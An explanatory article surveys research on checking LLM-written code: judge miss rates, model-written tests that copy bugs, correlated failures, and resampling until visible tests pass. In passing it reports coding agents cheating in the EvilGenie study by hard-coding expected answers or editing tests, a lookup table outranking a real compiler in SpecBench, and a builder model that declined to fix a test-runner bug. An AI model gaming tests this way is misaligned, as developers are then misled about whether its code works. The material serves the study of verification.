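Let w be the share of programs that are wrong, m the judge's miss rate, and f the share of correct programs that it rejects. Its overall accuracy is

(1 − w) × (1 − f) + w × (1 − m).

When few programs are wrong, a judge's miss rate, m, hardly affects its overall accuracy. If 10% of programs are wrong, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a miss rate of 100%. A judge that rejects 2% of the correct programs and accepts half of the wrong ones is 93.2% accurate. For this reason, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends separately measuring how often a judge accepts the errors that the working model actually makes.

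Bayer and colleagues took their C programs from a competition where the property holds in about 80% of cases, so always answering "holds" would be 80% accurate. So that this wouldn't score well on their benchmark, they chose 250 programs where the property holds and 250 where it doesn't, and reported the two results separately. All 14 models were right on more than 84% of the programs where the property holds, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 98.3% on the programs where the property holds and 92.0% on the violations. In programs of 101 to 200 lines, however, it caught only 77.7% of the violations, and Qwen3-32B caught 32.1%, down from 90.0% in the shortest programs. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning, so some might do better with it.

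### Current models and judges that run code

The most direct evidence on hidden failures comes from Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*. Part of their data consists of 1,046 contest programs that passed the standard tests before another user of the site found an input that broke them. Each judge received the problem and the program, gave a verdict, and, if it suspected a fault, supplied code to generate a failing input. The researchers then checked whether that input was legal and whether it really broke the program. Some judges could only read, while others could also run code:

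| Judge | Faulty programs rejected | Faulty programs broken by the judge's input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading only | 87.6% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running code | 67.4% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading only | 73.1% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running code | 63.2% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 75.7% | 67.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 found a failing input for two-thirds of these programs without running anything, and the best judge in the study did so for 77%. Current models can therefore read code and find many faults that a normal test suite has missed. These programs are well suited to such checks because contest problems are precisely worded and a solution doesn't depend on a large project. Claude still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the programs.

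The first column is misleading by itself, because a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. Qwen rejected 87.6% of the programs but could break only 10.9%. On a second set of hard problems, where two-thirds of the programs are faulty, 64.6% of its verdicts were correct, slightly fewer than if it had rejected every program.

Running code more than doubled the number of programs that Qwen and DeepSeek could break, but it also made both accept faulty ones more often. DeepSeek's miss rate rose from 26.9% to 36.8%, even though its overall accuracy on the second set rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. Perhaps a judge is more likely to consider a program correct after trying several inputs without finding a failure. If so, its own tests would have the same weakness as any other test suite, since passing them doesn't rule out failures on other inputs.

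Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen as a judge, which they called Arbiter. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it learned to favour rejection and almost stopped running code, because 85% of the training programs were faulty. They then gave most of the reward for finding an input that breaks the program. Arbiter found such inputs for 50.7% of the 1,046 programs, up from 31.5%, and rejected 83.4%.

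They also tried penalising the judge during training for accepting faulty code. On the hard problems of the second set, which has 210 correct and 420 faulty programs, their published rates imply these counts:

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 161 | 132 |
| Faulty programs accepted | 46 | 31 |
| Miss rate | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Error share among accepted programs | 22.2% | 19.0% |

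The penalty cut the miss rate by about a third, but the error share fell much less because the judge also accepted fewer correct programs. The final version of Arbiter doesn't use the penalty.

### Judging code from a stronger model

A judge's error rates can change when the model that writes the code changes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted patches that had failed the benchmark's tests. This also held for eight versions of a different agent, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. The most likely explanation is that stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to spot. The estimated miss rate of SWE-bench's own tests also rose with the model's ability. However, the benchmark's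 tests are sometimes too strict, so some of the accepted patches may be correct, and nobody has yet reviewed them by hand.

This makes it risky to measure a judge once and then rely on the result. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an old agent's correct patches and 20% of its wrong ones. A developer can then estimate the share of correct patches from the share that the judge accepts:

estimated share correct = (share accepted − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20).

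If 60% of the patches are correct, the judge accepts 62%, and the formula gives 60%. If a new agent also gets 60% right but makes subtler mistakes, and the judge accepts 30% of those mistakes, it accepts 66% of the new agent's patches overall and the formula gives 65.7%. The corrected figures show a 5.7-point improvement where there is none, a larger error than the four-point difference in the raw acceptance rates. In Li's data, correcting with the older version's error rates raised the average error in such comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of both versions' current output instead.

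### Detecting cheating and detecting omissions

Judges have done much better at recognising programs that cheat. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench in a folder that also contained the test cases and the script that runs them. An agent could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The researchers hid up to ten tests per problem from the agents and asked several models to judge the finished programs. On problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no mistakes.

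The study had only 12 known cases, too few to rank the better judges. The researchers read only the programs that a judge or another check had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so they could have missed cheating that no check had flagged.

Held-out tests added little. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one, but only seven of these were cheating. Of the other seven, three were correct but too slow, three used a shortcut that works for some inputs, and one missed an edge case. Three more shortcut programs, all from Claude Code, also passed the held-out tests.

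This success doesn't carry over to hidden edge-case failures, because the judges were told to check whether a program reads the test files, hard-codes outputs or recognises particular tests, not whether it is correct. EvilGenie classes an honest attempt that misses an edge case as legitimate, so a judge that passes it is right.

Cheating may also be easier to see than an honest mistake. A reader could question the two specific years in `return year in (2000, 2024)` without knowing the calendar rule. Nothing in `return year % 4 == 0` looks odd, so a judge has to supply both the missing rule and a year that breaks it. This explanation is an inference that none of the studies described here tests. EvilGenie differs from the studies of correctness in its programs, judges and question. A fair test would give the same judge both kinds of faulty program for the same tasks, ask whether each is correct,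 and compare the miss rates.

Cheating can also be hard to detect. Gabor and colleagues note that in another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, judges were substantially worse at detecting it in SWE-bench's large projects than in LiveCodeBench's short programs.

Omissions are not always hard to diagnose. When Jin and Chen's judges correctly rejected faulty code, their explanations gave the right type of fault 81% of the time for missing logic and about half the time for a wrong operator. These figures cover only faults the judges had caught, and "missing logic" may be a default diagnosis. One judge gave it for a digit-counting loop that had all its parts but stopped at 12 instead of 0.

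Whether a judge notices an omission probably depends on where the missing rule is written down. The leap-year rule appears many times in most models' training data. But a judge reviewing a change to Django's `escape()` will see that `urlize()` also needs updating only if it opens `urlize()` and works out how the two functions are connected.

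## Tests written by language models

To catch the faulty leap-year function, a model writing tests has to supply a year like 1900 and the expected answer, False. The computer runs the code, so the model doesn't have to trace it as a model judge does. But if the same model wrote the code, whatever made it leave out the century rule can also affect its tests.

### Omitted inputs and wrong assertions

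Suppose a developer asks the model that wrote `return year % 4 == 0` to test it, and the model answers with this:

```
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2028) == True
```

These tests omit the input that the code also overlooked. They all pass, and they would pass on a correct function too. The model might also add a fourth line:

```
assert is_leap(1900) == True
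```

This test is worse than no test, because it will fail if a developer later adds the century rule, and the developer may then undo the correction.

Researchers can tell such tests apart by running each one on a faulty program and on its corrected version. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, sort tests by the two results. Applied to the leap-year function, their scheme looks like this:

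| Test expects | Faulty code | Correct code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True for 2024 | Passes | Passes | Doesn't touch the fault |
| True for 1900 | Passes | Fails | Asserts the fault ("misguided") |
| False for 1900 | Fails | Passes | Exposes the fault ("effective") |
| True for 2023 | Fails | Fails | False alarm |

More tests like the one for 2024 would not help. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls this pattern "confirmatory self-testing". In one of its examples, Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a program to check solutions to a task. The program treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation gave it a default value. The model's tests did not reveal the mistake, because every test solution that the model expected its program to accept supplied the argument.

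Shared errors also occur in larger programs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions from coding agents in finite element analysis, a method for simulating things like the stress in a loaded beam. In 71 of them (28.5%), the code and the agent's own reference calculations shared an error or an unvalidated assumption. One program passed all of its agent's tests but failed four of five independent checks. Because the sample included only failed submissions, the 28.5% doesn't measure how often this happens in agents' work generally.

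### Writing the tests after the code

Developers often ask a model for code and then, in the same conversation, for tests of that code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the harm this order does. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept the programs that gave wrong outputs, except those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they then chose the remaining fault that was hardest to expose.

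They then compared two ways of getting tests. In one, the conversation history showed the model producing the faulty program, and the next message asked for unit tests. In the other, a new conversation contained only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. All five models did worse with the code in the conversation, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

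Another experiment used a new conversation every time and varied only the contents of the prompt. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 points. Removing the description and leaving only the code lowered it by a further 1.9 points. Once the models could see the code, they made little use of the description.

Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions alone and 7,789 when it had the code and instructions to question its own first answer, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Average line coverage was above 94% in both conditions for every model. The description-only tests often triggered fewer faults than the others but still detected more, which suggests that their advantage came from their expected outputs. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing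 tests didn't close the gap.

The independent tests still missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard ones. Their two measures, triggering and detection, do not cover how often the tests would reject correct code.

### Buggy code in the prompt

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen studied the same problem with real bugs, using the 318 Java methods and 13 model settings from their coverage study. When the prompt contained the buggy method, more tests asserted that the buggy behaviour was correct (3.84%) than exposed the bug (2.98%). When the prompt contained the fixed method, 0.46% asserted the buggy behaviour and 8.51% exposed the bug.

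One of the methods should report whether two strings have the same text, even if they are different types of Java object. The buggy version returned false whenever the types differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring "abc" stored as one type to count as different from "abc" stored as another.

The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from fixed code also wrote the most tests that asserted buggy behavior as correct when given buggy code, so stronger models were not safer. The correlation was 0.90 for the counts and 0.72 for the percentages. Perhaps stronger models follow the code they are given more closely.

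Most of the tests neither exposed the bug nor asserted it. Given buggy code, the models wrote an average of 3,541 tests each, of which 2,043 passed on both versions of the method, 138 asserted the bug and 104 exposed it. For at least 210 of the 318 methods, no test in the suite exposed or asserted the bug. In this data, failing to test the buggy behavior was therefore much more common than asserting it.

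A developer checking new code has no corrected version to show the model. The researchers tested a remedy in which the model describes what the method is meant to do, and this description replaces the code in the prompt. In a stronger version, the model is told to look for logical mistakes and missing checks before writing the description.

| The test writer sees | Tests exposing the bug | Tests asserting the bug | Methods with the bug exposed |
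|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 2.98% | 3.84% | 45 |
| Buggy code and description | 3.17% | 3.80% | 52 |
| Neither, only the surrounding class | 2.52% | 1.62% | 55 |
| Description only | 4.50% | 2.69% | 73 |
| Description only, stronger version | 4.98% | 1.91% | 87 |

Keeping the code next to the description removed most of the benefit. Asking for the same search for mistakes with the code in view also removed most of it, exposing the bug in 54 methods. The stronger description raised the share of false alarms from about 16% to 18%.

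A model writes the description after reading the buggy code, so the description can repeat the bug. Two people read all 318 of the stronger descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that 48 repeated the bug, 198 stated the correct behaviour and 72 did neither. Tests based on the 48 asserted the bug in half of the methods and exposed it in six. Tests based on the 198 correct descriptions exposed the bug in 80 methods and asserted it in 13. In at least 105 methods, then, the model had a correct description but wrote no test that either exposed or asserted the bug. A correct description mainly fixes the assertions, and the tests still need an input that triggers the bug.

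### Tests from the problem description alone

A model that sees only the problem statement has an advantage over one that also sees the code, but its tests can still be poor. Ma and colleagues had models write 50 complete tests, with inputs and expected outputs, for programming-contest problems. Many tests had wrong expected outputs and had to be discarded. The rest often detected under 60% of the wrong submissions, and they rejected every known wrong submission for fewer than 10% of problems. On 270 recent problems, TestChain, an existing method of this kind, detected 68.3% of wrong submissions with 50 tests, compared with 81.1% for random inputs whose expected outputs came from a correct solution.

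The models' solutions easily passed the tests the models had written. On AtCoder problems with official tests, the solutions did substantially better on the models' tests than on the official ones. The high pass rate could mean that the models' tests are easy or that they contain the same mistakes as the solutions, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Ma and colleagues also plotted wrong programs so that those with similar patterns of errors lay close together. Model-written programs formed tight clusters, while human-written ones were spread out. They concluded that models share systematic weaknesses. Some of the same researchers measured the similarity between wrong programs in *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). They recorded each program's results as a list with 1 for every passed test and −1 for every failed one, and computed the cosine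 similarity of each pair of lists. Most pairs of model-written programs scored above 0.8, and human submissions scored lower.

For lists of this kind, the similarity equals 1 minus twice the share of tests on which the two programs disagree, so 0.8 means they get the same result on 90% of tests. Two programs that each fail one test out of 20 score 0.8 even if they fail different tests. Programs that are nearly right will therefore score as similar on this measure, whatever their mistakes.

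Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, allow for the number of failures. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, and their failures are unrelated, the expected number of shared failures is

F₁ × F₂ / T.

If failures fell at random, two programs that each fail 5 of 50 tests would share half a failure on average. Across 224 problems and twelve models, programs shared far more failures than this calculation predicts, even when different models had written them. The calculation treats every test as equally likely to cause a failure, so some of the excess may only reflect that certain tests are hard for any program to pass. To limit this effect, the researchers analysed ordinary tests and edge-case tests separately. They also read some of the code and found that programs with different patterns of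 failure often had the same underlying fault.

Ma and colleagues found that tests built from model-generated data missed human mistakes much more often than they missed models' mistakes. This seems to make such tests well suited to checking model-written code, but the comparison only includes mistakes that some test caught. If models' tests miss the same cases that models' programs fail to handle, the affected programs count as correct and are left out. LeetCode's private tests did reject some of the model-written solutions that LiveCodeBench had accepted.

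### How often two checks miss the same fault

The value of a second check depends on whether it catches what the first one misses. Take a wrong program at random, and let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two checks. The chance that both miss is

m₁ × m₂ + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two misses tend to occur together. It equals

r × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂)),

with r as the correlation between the misses. If each check misses 20% of wrong programs and the misses are independent, r is zero and both miss 4%. If r is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.16, or 8%, and both miss 12%. If r is 1, both miss 20% and the second check adds nothing.

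In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, and one such check accepts 40 of them. Adding a second, independent check reduces that to 8, so the second check catches 80% of the wrong programs the first one missed. If the two checks have a correlation of 0.5, they accept 24, and the second catches only 40% of those the first missed.

Two checks, like independently drawn tests, can have correlated misses just because some faults are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of the wrong programs have easy faults that both checks always catch, and the other half have hard faults that each check independently misses 40% of the time. Each check then misses 20% of wrong programs overall. Both miss 16% of the hard faults, which is 8% of all wrong programs, twice the 4% that multiplying the overall miss rates would give. Keeping the two test writers apart can't remove this part of the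 covariance, because it comes from differences in how hard the faults are to catch. A second check with different strengths could remove it, and the correlation r could be negative if that check did best on the faults that the first misses most often.

### Using another model

Long before language models, software engineers tried to make programs fail independently by having different people write them. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system takes a majority vote on the output. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later work traced most of the joint failures to a small number of fault types and identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as one source.

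Using different models to write the programs helps somewhat in the same setting. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, that share fell below 30%.

These results concern programs, so they apply most directly when a second model writes a program to supply the expected outputs. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviews, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of which were code. One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded one set of reviews because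 its origin was doubtful, and the remaining records of same-model reviews can't be fully verified.

### Withholding the code and the conversation

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared several kinds of separation in one experiment, fixing the main hypotheses in advance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. It built each service five times and wrote its own tests each time. Other test writers then wrote tests in new conversations. The researchers ran every test suite on versions of the services containing 46 deliberately inserted faults.

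| Test writer | Sees | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, as builder | Specification, visible tests, own code | 85.1% |
| Claude, new conversation | Specification | 90.6% |
| Claude, new conversation | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| Claude, new conversation | Specification first, code later | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, new conversation | Specification first, code later | 85.1% |

Starting a new conversation helped, but changing the model didn't. Claude's two-stage suite did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34. For example, the builder had correctly tied each payment's identification key to the user, so that a repeated request would not charge twice. But its tests didn't check this, and they accepted a version that tied the key to the login session instead. Some of the improvement may come from the extra work, since the second writer used at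 least 67,000 additional tokens (the word fragments that models process). The study included only one model from another company, so it can't show whether GPT-5.5 was too similar to Claude or just weaker at this task.

Seeing the code appears to help here, whereas it did harm in the studies by Konstantinou and colleagues and by Zhao, Zhou and Cohen. The likely reason is that Claude's code was correct in all 15 runs, so it had no mistakes to copy. The test writers who saw the code also received altered versions of it that their tests had failed to catch, which would help in any case. Someone testing new code doesn't know whether it is correct. If they write tests from the specification before reading the code, and add others afterwards, the early tests won't copy the code's mistakes.

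The joint-miss formula also applies roughly to the two stages of Claude's suite. Over 230 attempts (46 faults, five runs each), the specification-only tests missed 17 and the later tests missed 37. If the misses were independent, both stages would miss the fault in about three attempts (17 × 37 / 230). Both missed it in ten, a correlation of about 0.33. In the later stage, Claude could see the earlier tests and was meant to add to them, so two writers working separately might share even more misses. Half of the ten joint misses came from a single fault in the equipment-loan service. Claude missed it in every run, with or without the code, and so did GPT-5.5.

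### Evidence from running the code

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that some checks, such as static analysers, proof checkers, and fuzzers, don't judge a program against a model's expectation. Fuzzers run a program on large numbers of generated inputs to detect crashes. A model's misreading of the task can't change whether the program crashes, but a crash detector, like any implicit oracle, would miss the 1900 error.

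Sending test results back to the model provides only a partly independent check on its tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen let models use error messages to revise tests that had failed to run. After three rounds with the buggy code in the prompt, the average model had gained about 18 tests that exposed a bug and 32 that asserted buggy behavior. With the description in place of the code, it gained 36 that exposed a bug and 18 that asserted buggy behavior. The error messages helped the models write tests that run, but whether those tests were right still depended on what else was in the prompt.

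The code that runs the tests can also be wrong. Sion and April found that theirs called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including correct ones. This bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests from the separate writers that they had counted as invalid. The builder had noticed the problem during one run and refused to change its code.

Running the leap-year function on 1900 shows only that it returns True. The right answer has to come from outside the model's reading of the task, such as from the published calendar rule or an established program. Comparing the function with `calendar.isleap` from Python's standard library on every year from 1900 to 2299 takes a fraction of a second and exposes all three errors.

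## What happens when code is selected or revised until visible tests pass

When a program fails its tests, a developer or script usually tries again, either by asking the model for a new program or by showing it the failed test and asking for a revision. They can repeat this until every visible test passes. Each attempt adds a chance of getting a correct program, but also of accepting a wrong one that passes the visible tests.

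### Sampling until a program passes

Let a be the chance that a newly generated program is correct for a particular task, and let m be the miss rate of the visible tests. If the tests accept every correct program, each attempt has three possible results:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | a |
| Wrong and accepted | (1 − a) × m |
| Wrong and rejected | (1 − a) × (1 − m) |

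The loop starts again after a rejection and ends as soon as the tests accept a program. A new attempt has the same probabilities as the previous one, so the number of earlier rejections makes no difference. The chance that the loop ends with a wrong program is therefore the chance of accepting a wrong program divided by the chance of accepting any program:

(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m).

If the visible tests miss 10% of wrong solutions and the model is right 20% of the time, the share of passing solutions that are wrong is 0.08 / 0.28, or 29%. On a task that the model gets right only 2% of the time, the share is 0.098 / 0.118, or 83%. Generating solutions until one passes still takes fewer than nine attempts on average, so the developer would probably not notice anything unusual about the run.

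Raising the limit from ten attempts to 1,000 only makes the loop more likely to end with an accepted program. It doesn't lower either figure. If a is 20% and m is 10%, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives about 200 correct programs, 80 wrong ones that pass, and 720 tasks without an accepted program. Sampling until something passes gives about 714 correct programs and 286 wrong ones, so the developer gets more than three times as many of both.

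The miss rate m in the formula is specific to one model, one task and one set of tests. Suppose a model writes the full leap-year rule 20% of the time and `return year % 4 == 0` the other 80% of the time. Tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 accept both versions, so m is 100% and the error share is 80%. The loop always stops at the first attempt, so the tests don't affect which program the developer gets.

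### Weaker models and harder tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first set out this limit and measured it on HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short Python problems. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task with each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on much larger test suites. Weaker models had a larger share of accepted programs that failed. They call this error share among accepted programs a false positive rate, but it is different from the miss rate.

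Some of the weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, no matter how many programs they generated. The formula shows how this can happen. With a at 20% and m at 10%, unlimited sampling ends with a correct program 71% of the time. A stronger model whose first attempt is correct 75% of the time does better without running any tests.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to fit the tests. That may be true, but a lower rate of correct code (a) is enough to raise the error share even if the miss rate (m) stays the same. With m fixed at 10%, the error share is 2.4% for a model that is right 80% of the time and 29% for one that is right 20% of the time. In the rough estimates from the SWE-ABS scores, weaker models had lower miss rates, but their accepted patches were still wrong more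 often.

The error share also rose with the number of attempts, which at first seems to contradict the formula. For any single task it stays constant, but tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks leave the loop after an attempt or two, so most of the later attempts go to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put 58% of tasks in the easy group, where the model is right 87% of the time, and 42% in the hard group, where it is right 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. Those values give the following results:

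| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | No accepted program | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 23.9% |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 28.4% |

By the third attempt, 97% of the remaining tasks are hard, and 58% of the programs that pass the tests on that attempt are wrong.

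Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the second attempt still has a small positive value and the third has a negative one, so the developer should stop after two. If the harm is twice as large, one attempt is best. If it is ten times as large, even the first attempt has a negative value, and the developer shouldn't use this model with these tests. These calculations ignore the cost of computing time. When Stroebl and colleagues replayed their actual samples with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined.

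Most of the effect came from tasks whose original tests were poor, which made up nearly half of the HumanEval tasks and 40% of the MBPP tasks in the analysis. Some of the failures are disputable, for example where a problem doesn't specify whether an empty list should produce an empty list or an error. The error share rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

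### Choosing among several programs

The formula assumes that the loop takes the first program that passes. A developer could instead generate many programs and use further evidence to choose among those that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) presents a method for dividing a computing budget among more samples, a mix of generating models and repeated calls to a verifier (any automatic check that accepts or rejects programs). The method first measures the verifier's errors, and it accounts for correlation between models and between repeated calls. For example, rerunning an ordinary test suite on the same program normally gives the same result.

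Adding more tests from one source may not improve selection much either. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied selection from 64 candidate programs when the model writing the tests worked from a false premise. Using more than five tests gave only a limited reduction in avoidable wrong choices, because every new test came from the same premise. In the leap-year example, a test writer who believes that 1900 was a leap year could add tests for 1800 and 1700, and each one would favour the faulty programs.

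Errors in the other direction matter too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks for one benchmark, including 24 that rejected correct work and two that accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. They argue that false acceptances limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, while false rejections only cost the model credit. This is right if the tests never accept a wrong program, because the loop then continues until it finds a correct one that the tests accept. If the tests do accept some wrong programs, false rejections raise the error share, as they do for a single attempt. When the tests reject a share f of correct programs, the formula becomes

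(1 − a)m / (a(1 − f) + (1 − a)m).

With a at 20% and m at 10%, tests that reject half of the correct programs raise the error share from 29% to 44%.

Most studies use a benchmark's own tests to score the program that a selection method chooses, so they can easily overestimate how well the method works. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a contest problem in which one candidate program passed all the benchmark's tests but failed on a newly generated input. The benchmark would have counted a method that chose this program as successful.

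### Revising a program after a failed test

Unlike repeated sampling, which discards everything about a failed program, a revision loop returns the failure to the model, so the next version can be better than a fresh attempt. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, studied such loops in 2,705 runs on 31 small Python tasks. A program succeeded only if it passed both functional tests and security tests, which checked that it resisted attack. The researchers split each task's tests into visible and held-out sets by kind of behaviour, so that the held-out tests would not just repeat the visible ones with slightly different values. The model saw only failures on the visible tests and could revise its program at most twice.

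Five models wrote 465 programs from the task descriptions alone. The feedback runs started from these same programs, so any difference in the results came from the revisions. In a separate condition, the models wrote 465 new programs with all the visible tests in the prompt. Each row of the table starts from 465 programs:

| What the model received | Passed all visible tests | Of these, failed a held-out test | Share |
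|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 213 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Description, then full logs of any failures | 360 | 49 | 13.6% |
| Description, then a short list of selected failures | 360 | 50 | 13.9% |
| Description and all visible tests | 389 | 73 | 18.8% |

The loop didn't revise the first 213 programs because they had already passed. With full logs, the other 147 programs that passed had been revised, and 37 of them (25%) failed a held-out test. These revised programs were therefore more than four times as likely to contain a hidden failure as those that passed at once. As with repeated sampling, this doesn't mean that revision made the code worse, because programs that fail at first tend to come from tasks that are harder for the model.

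Feedback also improved many programs in the same runs. With full logs, the number of programs that passed both sets of tests rose from 201 to 311. Liang and colleagues found that after revision with full logs, 83 programs that had failed the held-out tests passed them, while three that had passed now failed. With the short lists, 80 programs went from failing to passing and none went from passing to failing. A repair prompted by one visible failure can thus fix related behaviour that the model was never shown. For example, one program left some special characters unescaped in a web page. After a single visible failure, the model wrote a version that also passed every held-out security test.

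But feedback cannot repair a failure that no visible test detects. On 11 of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the visible tests in advance and wrote five programs for each task. All 55 programs passed those tests on the first attempt, so none were revised. At least five of them failed held-out tests, and the paper's published success rates imply that ten did. Allowing 20 revisions instead of two would have changed nothing. The loop would also never revise the faulty leap-year line, because it passes all three of its tests.

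Including the visible tests in the prompt gave the highest error share, 18.8%, but also the most programs that passed both sets of tests, 316. It raised success on the held-out tests in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in two, for an average gain of 19.3 points across all nine. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's held-out success fell from 89.1% to 81.8% on the benchmark where it had passed every visible test. All the runs use the same 31 tasks, so the uncertainty is large, and no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liang and colleagues present the pooled counts in the table as a diagnosis rather than as estimates for secure code in general.

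### Building large programs against visible tests

Coding agents that build whole systems go through many more rounds of revision. *SpecBench*, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 30 such tasks, ranging from a JSON parser, whose reference program has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, whose reference program has about 110,000. The visible tests exercise features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them. The specification requires these combinations, and each reference program passes both sets of tests.

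The SQL database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones shows why combining SQL features is difficult. In a query for all departments with more than ten employees, the GROUP BY code needs the department name that JOIN added to each row, and the HAVING code, which filters the groups, needs the counts. The agent wrote separate pieces of code with no shared record of columns, table names and running totals, so the GROUP BY code could not find the columns that a JOIN had added.

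An agent that sees only single-feature tests gets no signal that it needs this shared record, and adding it late may mean redesigning most of the program. The 35% figure is rough because the task has only 11 held-out tests, so each counts for about nine percentage points.

Across the benchmark, larger tasks had larger gaps between the visible and held-out pass rates. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The results section gives 27 points and specifies that this is the increase in the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds. The average gap also grew. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is a weak predictor for any single run, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

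Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways in which parts of a large program can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 features form 4,950. Their visible test suites didn't grow to match:

| Size of reference program | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
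| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

The largest programs had almost nine times as much code per visible test as the smallest. Some of the trend may therefore come from sparser testing rather than program size, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, had smaller gaps. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the visible results barely distinguished them. The gaps differed because the weaker models did much worse on the held-out tests. Strong models still had gaps, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods Zhao and colleagues tried.

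A search method decides which version of a program the agent should work on next, and which to submit. More search did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and held-out pass rates, as it should have if it simply gave the agent time to finish. Among the worst runs, the gap often widened. In one attempt at the C compiler, the agent wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search ranked a lookup table above this compiler because it scored versions by visible tests alone. The typical gap rose less with a method that follows a single line of revisions and keeps the best version so far.

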